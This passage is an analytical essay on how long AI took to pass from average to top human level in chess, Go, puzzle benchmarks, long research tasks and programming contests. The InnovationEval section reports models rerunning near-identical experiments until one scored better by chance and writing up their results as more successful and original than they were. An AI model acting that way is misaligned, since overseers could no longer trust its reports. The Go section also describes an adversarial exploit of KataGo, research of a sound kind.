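In chess, even this part took about nine years. Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title, in 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Those nine years are more than a fifth of the 40 years from 1957 to 1997. If the endpoint is instead Rybka's rating in 2006, it took 18 years. It may have looked quicker to the public, because Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4 to 2 in February 1996 (Internet Chess Club, 2025) and lost to it 15 months later.

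In 1968, the chess player David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½ in 1978, but lost 4 to 0 to Deep Thought in 1989.

Specialists disagreed about how close chess machines were to world-champion level. Around 1990, a group led by Hans Berliner, who had built HiTech, concluded that searching further ahead without adding more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's developers predicted that a machine searching 14 or 15 half-moves ahead, and further in critical lines, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue ended up between the two forecasts.

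In Go, the last part took months. computer-go.info, which lists matches between people and Go programs, gives these dates for AlphaGo:

- 5–9 October 2015: beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, 5 to 0.
- 8–14 March 2016: beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the best players in the world, 4 to 1.
- 23–27 May 2017: beat Ke Jie 3 to 0.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after its first win over a professional, and it beat Ke Jie just under 20 months after that first win. The longer interval is about 3% of the 49 years between Zobrist's Go program and the win over Ke Jie.

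The final interval was short partly because professional Go players are close together in strength. If one professional grade is worth a third of a handicap stone, as computer-go.info assumes, the seven grades from 2 dan to 9 dan span only two and a third stones. Programs gaining a stone a year would cover that in a little over two years, so a short final interval would be likely even if progress had stayed at its usual rate. But AlphaGo was already much better than Fan Hui when they played, so the five months don't measure how long the field took to get from his level to Lee Sedol's. AlphaGo may also have jumped ahead of the earlier trend.

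### Programs with exploitable weaknesses

A program's apparent strength can depend on how well its opponent knows it. In 1995, trainee professionals of about amateur 6-dan strength gave the Go program HandTalk a 13-stone handicap. Two of the three who had played it only once before lost to it. In 1998, Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur ranked 5 kyu, gave HandTalk 20 stones and won, after spending many games looking for its weaknesses.

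At one grade per stone, the first result puts HandTalk at about 8 kyu and the second at about 25 kyu, close to a beginner. Gailly used the version on sale to the public, which may have been weaker than the tournament version, but according to computer-go.info his practice mattered more. HandTalk could therefore be well inside the human range or near the bottom of it, depending on its opponent. Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit this way because they choose moves partly at random, so an opponent cannot be sure they will repeat a mistake.

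People later found weaknesses in much stronger programs. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that outplays top professionals in ordinary games. Their program exploited an error in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a ring. It slowly surrounded such a group, and KataGo responded too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

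Whether this changes the crossing time for Go depends on the endpoint. If AI only has to beat the best players in ordinary games, 2017 still stands, because nobody had found this attack in normal play and it took a specially trained program to discover it. If AI has to beat everyone, including people who have studied its weaknesses, the crossing was still incomplete in 2023, 55 years after Zobrist's program. The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* treats these as two stages. It gives a StarCraft II system as another example of the first, because someone found a way to exploit the system after it had beaten Serral, then the top player. It considers chess programs to have reached the second, where even playing to a program's weaknesses does not help people.

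### Grace's case for a slow crossing

Katja Grace argued in 2015 that AI crosses the human range slowly, based on histories like these. Besides chess and Go, she cited backgammon, where she put the crossing at about two decades. In limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that programs took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015.

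Grace saw the same gradual progress in machine translation and self-driving cars, though these are harder to measure. The clearest cases of AI crossing the human range in only years were narrow or easy tasks, such as arithmetic, simple perception and easy board games. She also argued that if AI crossed the human range slowly in each skill, and at a different time for each, combining many skills would not make progress faster.

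Grace recognised that general AI might be different, since chess, Go, backgammon and poker are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. Chess may also have improved mainly through faster computers, and doubling a computer's power raises a chess program's rating by only 30 to 60 points. She estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. Brain size varies by about 10% from person to person, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Because the correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, this corresponds to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for about half of the variation in chess skill, and one standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 points, the gain is about 300 points.

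At 300 points per doubling of computing power, the rate Grace's estimate suggests for brains, getting from a rating of 800 to Kasparov's 2851 takes about seven doublings. At the 30 to 60 points chess programs gain, it takes between 34 and 68. Weaker chess programs gain more from faster hardware, so the real number for chess would be lower, but probably still well above seven. An AI system that improved at the rate suggested for brains could therefore pass through the human range much faster than chess programs did. However, Grace's estimate relies on differences between people, and nobody has tested what doubling a brain would do.

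## Learning new concepts and practising faster

Chess programs reached the top of the human range through decades of small gains. Go programs also took decades, but covered the last part of the range in months. One possible explanation is that progress has two stages. The first is finding a new concept, meaning a rule, representation or method that makes a previously unsolvable kind of task solvable. The second is practice, which turns the concept into skill and which machines can do much faster than people. If so, AI might be stuck below some level for years, then pass quickly through the levels above it.

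This two-stage account is a hypothesis with two versions, which need different evidence. In the version about a whole field, researchers find a new method and then scale it up with more computing power, data and engineering. In the version about a single system, an AI facing an unfamiliar task first learns how the task works and then improves with practice. One version can be true without the other. For example, chess programs of the 1980s got better every year because people improved them, although most learned nothing from the games they played.

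An essay from the research group Epoch AI measures progress in AI software by how much the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls each year. The author's best guess is a tenfold reduction, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. At that rate, training should have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two have fairly similar designs.

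The essay's explanation is that a few innovations help more as training runs get larger. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extending that trend to runs about three million times larger again gives a factor of over 20,000. If this is right, most of the gain came from using two ideas on a larger scale: the Transformer and "Chinchilla rebalancing", a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. But the extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the author thinks better training data also explains much of the progress.

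*An apple picking model for AI R&D* similarly distinguishes deep ideas from refinements. Its examples of deep ideas include Muon, a 2024 training method that cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public speed contest from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Its examples of refinements include a program for graphics chips that an AI system wrote, which beat the best human version by more than 15%. The engineers who set that task found the AI's strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

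There may not always be a clear first stage. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) describes large software projects in which a clever reframing suddenly makes the work straightforward, and others that are a long grind with no such moment. The author did not know which kind AI progress would resemble.

### Practice speed

Practice speed is how fast skill grows once the concept is there:

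practice speed = gain per attempt × attempts per hour

In an invented game, a person and a program both know the rules, start as beginners and end up 2,000 rating points stronger.

| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Games needed | 10,000 | 5 million |
| Games played | 5 a day, or about 0.21 an hour | 100,000 an hour |
| Gain per game | 0.2 points | 0.0004 points |
| Practice speed | About 0.042 points an hour | 40 points an hour |
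| Time needed | About 5.5 years | 50 hours |

The program learns 1/500 as much from each game but plays 480,000 times as many games an hour, so it improves 960 times as fast. The gain per game is an average, and a beginner may gain several points from one game while a champion may gain nothing from a hundred.

Practice speed differs from working speed, which is how fast a trained system completes one task. A chess program that no longer learns can play thousands of games an hour, but its practice speed is zero. Developers can raise the number of attempts per hour by running many copies at once, without making any single game faster.

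Machines have less of an advantage when attempts are slow or expensive. Second Thoughts points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. The same essay estimates that reinforcement learning yields roughly one bit of information per attempted task, because the system learns little more than whether it succeeded. A system that practised month-long projects one at a time would collect 12 bits a year. A thousand copies would together collect 12,000 bits a year, but each attempt would still take a month.

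### Search, learned evaluation and self-play

The history of Go supports the field version quite well. Faster computers did little to improve Go programs in the early 2000s, until Monte Carlo tree search let the programs use more computing power to play better.

Learned evaluation was another new method. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built in 2015, combined search with neural networks, large mathematical functions that a computer adjusts to fit examples. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated which side was winning. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from games between people.

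AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random moves and learned only from self-play. At each turn, it used search to find a better move than its network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to prefer that move before searching and to predict the winner, which made the next round of search stronger. AlphaZero applied almost the same procedure to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for control of a map.

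| System | Game | Practice | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 4.9 million games | 3 days | Beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network (2017) | Go | 29 million games | 40 days | Beat the version that had beaten Ke Jie 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017–18) | Chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | Passed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about 4 hours |
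| OpenAI Five (2018–19) | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years of play | 10 months | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

During its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 games an hour, close to the rate of the invented program. AlphaZero played almost 5 million chess games an hour, largely because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate them.

AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best human chess player's level in less than four hours, while AI as a field took 40 to 49 years to cross the human range. The four hours include only practice, not the decades other researchers spent finding the methods DeepMind started with. DeepMind's own tests show how much such methods can improve play. In its Go program AlphaGo Zero, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and merging the program's two networks into one added about 600 more. The finished program was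 rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

Scaling up a method can also take a field much longer than training one system. Go programs improved for about nine years between the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's first win over a professional. From the 1950s until after they had passed the best humans, chess programs used the same basic approach of searching ahead and scoring positions with handwritten rules. If that approach was the new concept in chess, the second stage lasted about half a century. The two-stage account therefore implies a short crossing only if the second stage is fast for the whole field.

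OpenAI Five is the clearest case of a system succeeding mainly through more practice. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had expected games as long and complicated as Dota 2 to require fundamentally new methods. OpenAI used an existing reinforcement learning method on a much larger scale. After about 10,000 years of play, the system lost to professionals in August 2018. It beat the world champions in April 2019, though the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. It had practised about 54,000 times as fast as a person playing without sleep.

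During those ten months, the developers kept changing the network and adapting it to new versions of Dota. They later trained a new system from scratch with the final design. It took two months and won over 98% of its games against the old one, so the final design needed much less than ten months of practice.

These systems relied on a huge number of attempts. Research on Atari video games shows how much more a system can learn from each attempt. DeepMind's DQN (2015) practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional tester it was compared with had about two hours. It reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games. In 2021, EfficientZero had about two hours of play per game, and its median result across 26 games was 109% of the human score. It learned to predict how a game would respond to its actions and used those predictions to plan, which let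 it learn more from each real attempt. The human score came from a tester with little practice, so the result does not show that EfficientZero was near the top of the human range.

Developers have since turned to general-purpose models, which apply broad knowledge to games they have not practised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has finished *Pokémon FireRed*.

### Grasping unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, tests the first stage directly. Its score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game.

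Two leading models scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

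| Date | Model | Standard test | With the model's reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
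| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

When its reasoning was kept between moves, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. AI went from almost complete failure to beating the median player in about six months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the model's launch, so the exact efficiency figures are somewhat uncertain.

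The comparison is also with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human result as the baseline for each level. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it changed this after finding that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score under that baseline. Beating the median newcomer doesn't show how AI compares with the best players after practice.

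ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. This is the closest anyone comes to stating the account for a single system, but the second stage, practice, matters little here because the games are small and predictable, and a player who knows the rules has little left to learn. In chess, people learn the rules in an afternoon and then need years of practice.

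The claim that models play efficiently once they understand a game is circular if the only sign of understanding is that they start playing efficiently. The notes that models keep provide some separate evidence. Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation, so researchers can check whether it wrote down the correct rule before its play improved.

The table's two columns also show that GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 30 points higher when it can keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Some of the low scores therefore came from models losing track of what they had learned, which can look just like a failure to understand the game.

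In 2025, Second Thoughts doubted that language models could learn new concepts from a few examples without further training. The author suspected that examples only reminded models of ideas they already had, because the models did so badly on the earlier ARC puzzles. The 2026 results make this much less likely, at least for small puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Its agents try short batches of actions to test guesses about the rules, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. They keep everything they learn about a game in those files and their working context.

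Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, none decisive on its own. This does not fit well with the idea of one new method followed by scaling.

### Learning over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, tests agents on 134 much longer tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. One task is to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. According to recorded estimates, a human expert would need 57.2 hours per task on average, and up to 320. Agents work for at least 12 hours, running their own tests and submitting their work to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments.

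Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, Smax is the score at which the curve levels off, and tmid is the time at which it reaches half of that score. β sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 60 points for Smax, one hour for tmid and 1 for β, an agent scores 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. For the five models tested, the fitted curves accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in the averages. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

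Some curves for individual tasks rise smoothly, while others have long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. If a hundred agents each had a single moment of insight at a different time, their average could still rise smoothly. The smooth average is therefore no evidence against two stages on a single task, and the plateaus are compatible with them.

*EdgeBench* offers its own explanation. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes related ones easier to reach. If x is the share already achieved, then

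dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

In a rival to the two-stage account, progress comes from many small discoveries, each of which helps with the next, instead of one concept followed by practice. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, then speeds up, and slows again when little remains to be discovered. This account predicts the observed curve, but so do other theories. A similar S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution had a typical error of 0.398 points, compared with 0.390 for the curve this account predicts.

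An agent's best score would rise over time even if it learned nothing, because more attempts mean more chances of a lucky one. To test whether Claude Opus 4.8 was learning, the researchers gave it twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or as six fresh two-hour attempts of which only the best counted. It scored 43.0 in the continuous run and 36.1 with the fresh attempts, so it was learning from experience.

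Newer models also learned faster. On 18 tasks where models had similar scores at the first attempt, the gain over two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the leading models shows the gain doubling about every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best result, though these models did not consistently submit more often. In terms of the formula, the gain per attempt rose more than the number of attempts.

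This trend covers only 18 tasks and less than a year of models. It also can't continue for long, because scores are capped at 100. If a model already gained 30 points in two hours, two more doublings of that gain would exceed the cap. Similar first scores don't fully rule out differences in knowledge, since a newer model might know better methods that only become useful later in the run.

GPT-5.5 came second on *EdgeBench* with 48.4 points but scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. EdgeBench covers many subjects that models were trained on, whereas the ARC games are meant to be new. The setups also differ in that EdgeBench agents keep files and long histories, which probably makes it easier for them to build on what they have learned.

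### Inventing a training method

Researchers can also test AI on the first stage for a whole field by asking it to find a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an October test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to devise a way to improve a language model after its main training, with 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a human method published in January 2026 that neither model had seen.

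SDPO helps a model improve more from each attempt. In common forms of reinforcement learning, the training signal is little more than whether the answer was right. With SDPO, the model re-evaluates its attempt using feedback such as an error message, and training moves it towards the choices it would make if it had that feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, notes that this needs no extra attempts.

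Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. The remaining gain apparently came from copying methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look more successful and more original than they were.

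Newer models had probably seen SDPO in training, but they still did not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Claude Fable 5 also fell short when it had the text of the paper. Knowing the idea was therefore not enough, which is evidence against the view that progress is quick once a model has the right concept.

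*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose original authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

AI has done far better in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. AI can therefore contribute to major results in one field while failing to find a modest new method in another. Practice speed may be part of the reason, because a model can try and reject many proof steps in an hour, while a machine learning experiment takes much longer and gives a noisy result.

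Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers distinguish working exhaustively through a well-defined problem from creating a new idea. They are designing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test the ability to create new ideas. The recent proofs may already count as new ideas, depending on how much of an argument has to be original.

### Concepts that come from practice

AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can learn concepts by practising. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, and later preferred some variations that people had not known. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to master these sequences, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Researchers later extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters,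 who then did better on positions that required those ideas.

A defender of the two-stage account could reply that self-play with search was the real concept and that ladders are a detail learned through practice. But then the same event can belong to either stage, depending on the scale at which one describes it. Ladders are a detail within Go as a field, but a system that can't yet read them is missing a rule that makes a whole class of positions solvable.

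AI systems also learn new concepts within much shorter runs. In a maze game from ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra was used in a setup that allowed it to write programs. It began with a program for finding its way around, and later added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved, both small new concepts it learned by playing.

In the gravitational-wave task, a GPT-5.5 agent submitted 224 attempts over 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. Feedback had shown that its estimates of the motion of the two black holes were the main weakness, so it focused on calibrating their masses. Over 17 submissions, it raised that part of the score from 64.2 to 89.0, which added about 7 points to its total. The agent then worked on the remaining errors in the signal from one detector and raised that part of the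 score from roughly 47 to 95. Its total rose from 42.8 to 67.0 through several rounds of finding a problem and then working on it.

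## Competitive programming from average contestant to first place

AI went from the middle of the field to first place in programming contests in about four and a half years, between February 2022 and mid-2026. Contestants work out how to solve a problem and write a program, which the judges run on hidden tests with limits on time and memory. Because a computer can mark each attempt within seconds, AI can practise programming much as it practises a board game.

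### How contests rank people

Codeforces is a website whose live contests attract thousands of people, from novices to some of the world's best programmers. Its ratings use the Elo formula to predict which of two contestants will finish higher in a contest. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how to rate a model in the same way. The researchers gave the model the problems from 12 past contests, all more recent than its training data, worked out where its scores would have placed it, and found the rating that made those places most likely.

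Three other contests bring together the strongest people:

- The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary school students. They work alone on six problems over two days, with 100 points for each problem and part marks for solving easier versions. The top twelfth win gold, and half of all contestants win a medal.
- The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a program that fails any test earns nothing. According to ICPC, 60,948 students took part in the 2026 season, and up to 140 universities qualify for the World Finals.
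- AtCoder, a Japanese website, holds annual finals in two divisions. Algorithm problems have exact solutions. Heuristic problems are too hard to solve perfectly, so contestants compete for the best solution they can find.

Few skills have as complete a public record of human performance as competitive programming. But the record leaves out people who have never programmed or don't compete, and what a percentile means depends on who enters the contest. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that one of its systems was at the 93rd percentile on Codeforces but only the 49th at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where each country sends its best students.

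### From the median to first place

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, was the first AI system to reach the level of an average contestant. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that it would have finished in the top 54.3% on average in ten Codeforces contests. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) gives its rating as 1238, within the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. OpenAI later put a slightly higher rating, 1258, at only the 62nd percentile (the top 38%), so AlphaCode's position changes by ten percentage points or more depending on the comparison group.

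The table shows the main results since then. The 2025 dates come from the Competitive Programming Hall Of Fame, an archive of championship results.

| Date | System | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | Codeforces, simulated | Rating 1238, close to the median entrant |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Codeforces, simulated | 85th percentile |
| May 2024 (release) | GPT-4o | Codeforces, simulated | Rating 808, 11th percentile |
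| September 2024 | o1-ioi | Codeforces, simulated | Rating 1807, 93rd percentile |
| September 2024 | o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 213 of 600 points, 49th percentile |
| December 2024 | o3 | Codeforces, simulated | Rating 2724, 99.8th percentile |
| July 2025 | OpenAI system | AtCoder heuristic final | Second place |
| August 2025 | OpenAI system | IOI 2025 | 98th percentile, behind five people |
| September 2025 | OpenAI system | ICPC World Finals | All 12 problems, enough for first place |
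| Mid-2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder algorithm final | First place, 8,300 points to 4,300 |
| August 2026 | NVIDIA system | IOI 2026 | 535.4 points; best person 498.27 |

At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 problems. An experimental OpenAI model solved the hardest problem, which no human team solved, after nine submissions. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have ranked second among the university teams (Google DeepMind, 2025).

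AI beat the best human contestants by a much clearer margin at the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system played an exhibition match against the finalists. Two hours in, it was stuck on two of the five problems, but no human had solved more than one. It solved one of the two after about three hours and the other near the end. OpenAI researcher Borys Minaiev said the company's system from six months earlier could not have solved most of the problems.

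The IOI followed in August, with nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China came first with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 during the contest, before the problems became public. The olympiad did not supervise the run or count it in the official ranking. The team later ran a simpler version five times and got scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one of those runs scored below Xu.

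### From mass sampling to reasoning

AlphaCode relied on enormous numbers of attempts. It wrote up to a million programs for a problem, then used filtering and grouping to choose ten to submit. If each program has a probability p of being correct, the probability that n programs include at least one correct one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being correct, a million programs will almost certainly include a correct one, but ten picked at random from that million will have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. The method's success therefore depends heavily on how well the system can recognise a good program.

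In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Programming problems suit this training because tests can score each answer automatically. GPT-4o, which had no such training, was rated 808. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 1258, and its successor, o1, reached 1673 after further training.

OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming to create o1-ioi, which was rated 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the examples in the problem statement raised the rating to 2092, and a more elaborate selection method raised it to 2214. At the IOI, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs it had also written. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

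This earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The system had often written a better program than the ones it submitted but had not selected it.

The next model, o3, learned to check its own work. Alongside a fast solution, it often wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem and compared their outputs. On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. These were the programs, out of about 1,000 for each problem, on which it had spent the most computation.

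Sampling still mattered. On one Codeforces problem, only 9 of o3's 1,162 attempts were correct, and o3 got credit because a learned scoring function put a correct one among its ten submissions.

More recent systems spend even more computation on each problem. OpenAI's AtCoder entry was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a little extra software that let it use more computing power during the contest. NVIDIA's system wrote 1,800 programs per problem over five rounds. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten and used their scores to write better ones. It wrote the other 1,000 in the last round.

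Ficek and colleagues also measured what each step added to a much smaller model on the 2025 IOI problems:

| Stage | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 130 |
| After copying a stronger model's worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of attempts and feedback | 468 |

The gold threshold that year was 438.3. Most of the model's progress came from imitating a better model and from extra computation during the contest. Reinforcement learning added only 11 points, perhaps because the worked solutions had already taught the model most of what reinforcement learning could.

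The training method may also have limited the gain. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and learned from them only if some succeeded and others failed. If its chance of solving a problem is one in 100, at least one of the 16 attempts will succeed only about 15% of the time. A model therefore learns very little this way from problems far beyond its ability.

### Does this fit a new concept followed by practice?

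Progress from mid-2024 fits the two-stage account fairly well. The new method was reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and more training then raised the ratings of OpenAI's models from 808 for GPT-4o to 2724 for o3 in about seven months.

Some contestants had expected AI to stop well short of that. In a Codeforces discussion started by sberens in September 2024, one commenter doubted that "this particular type of AI" could become a grandmaster, a title that requires a rating of 2400. The commenter argued that hard problems need many steps of reasoning, and that the chance of getting them all right falls exponentially with the number of steps. With an even chance at each of ten steps, only one attempt in 1,024 would succeed. OpenAI announced o3 three months later. The argument may be correct for a system that only guesses and filters, but it is much weaker for one that can find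 and correct its own mistakes along the way.

The two-stage account fits the full rise from average contestant to first place less well, because AlphaCode was already solving contest problems in 2022 and AlphaCode 2 had reached the 85th percentile without this kind of reasoning. Hand-built selection also added 407 rating points to o1-ioi, three times as many as the extra reinforcement learning that turned o1 into o1-ioi. Training also produced a useful new method, o3's way of checking its solutions. Progress in contest programming looks more like several methods added on top of one another, each of which raised performance further when given more computing power.

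NVIDIA's small model practiced quickly but learned little from each attempt. Its reinforcement learning run used about 40,000 attempts, which would take a person 22 years at five problems a day, yet the model gained only those 11 points.

### How long the crossing took

The crossing time depends on which system marks the start and which contest marks the end.

| Starting point | Level | Until the 2025 ICPC finals | Until the 2026 AtCoder final |
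|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, February 2022 | About the median entrant | 3 years 7 months | About 4½ years |
| AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | 85th percentile | 1 year 9 months | About 2½ years |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 11th percentile | 1 year 4 months | Just over 2 years |

The time to first place is shortest when measured from the lowest starting level, although it should be longest. This is because GPT-4o came out two years after AlphaCode but was much weaker at contests. GPT-4o was a general-purpose chatbot model, whereas AlphaCode was built for contests and could choose from up to a million attempts.

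AlphaCode was already well above the 11th percentile in 2022, so GPT-4o was not the first AI system to reach that level. AI therefore took at least about four and a half years to get from there to first place. The figure of just over two years covers only the improvement in one company's general-purpose models.

Even AlphaCode was above a true beginner. In *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs*, arvindr9, a contestant in the top 1% on Codeforces, estimates that people often need a couple of months of practice to reach its level. The same contestant found in 2023 that ChatGPT passed only some of the tests on beginners' problems, but was convinced by spring 2025 that o3 was the better programmer. No contest results show when AI passed beginners, but it was probably not long before AlphaCode, since one commenter in the 2024 discussion recalled earlier contest programs as barely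 coherent.

The 2026 AtCoder final is a better endpoint than the ICPC, which is only for students, because it tested AI against many of the best contestants of any age. At the IOI, AI went from the 49th percentile to beating the top contestant in just under two years. These dates don't apply to heuristic contests. OpenAI's system led for part of the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, but the contestant Psyho overtook it.

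### Why the games took longer

Chess, draughts and Go each took more than 30 years. The best Codeforces rating rose by 1,486 points in the 2 years and 10 months between AlphaCode and o3. That is about 525 points a year, roughly ten times the rate for chess between 1957 and 1997. The two scales use the same formula, but a point may not represent the same difference in skill on both.

The pace of progress through the last part of the range looks less unusual. In December 2024, o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active contestants on Codeforces, and an AI system won the AtCoder final about a year and a half later. AlphaGo took a similar time, 20 months, to go from beating its first professional to beating the world's top player.

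Several differences make it hard to tell whether programming is easier for AI than chess or Go:

- **Effort.** Researchers largely ignored draughts for decades, and small teams wrote most of the early game programs. Some of the world's richest companies now compete to build models that can program, because the skill is so valuable commercially.
- **Computing power.** Chess programmers began with the computers of the 1950s and had to wait for faster ones. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 advanced AI chips at once during the 2026 IOI.
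- **Earlier work.** AlphaCode started with a method for training language models and over 715 gigabytes of existing code. NVIDIA trained its models on 22,000 problems, many of them from two decades of contests. The crossing time leaves out the years it took people to produce all this.
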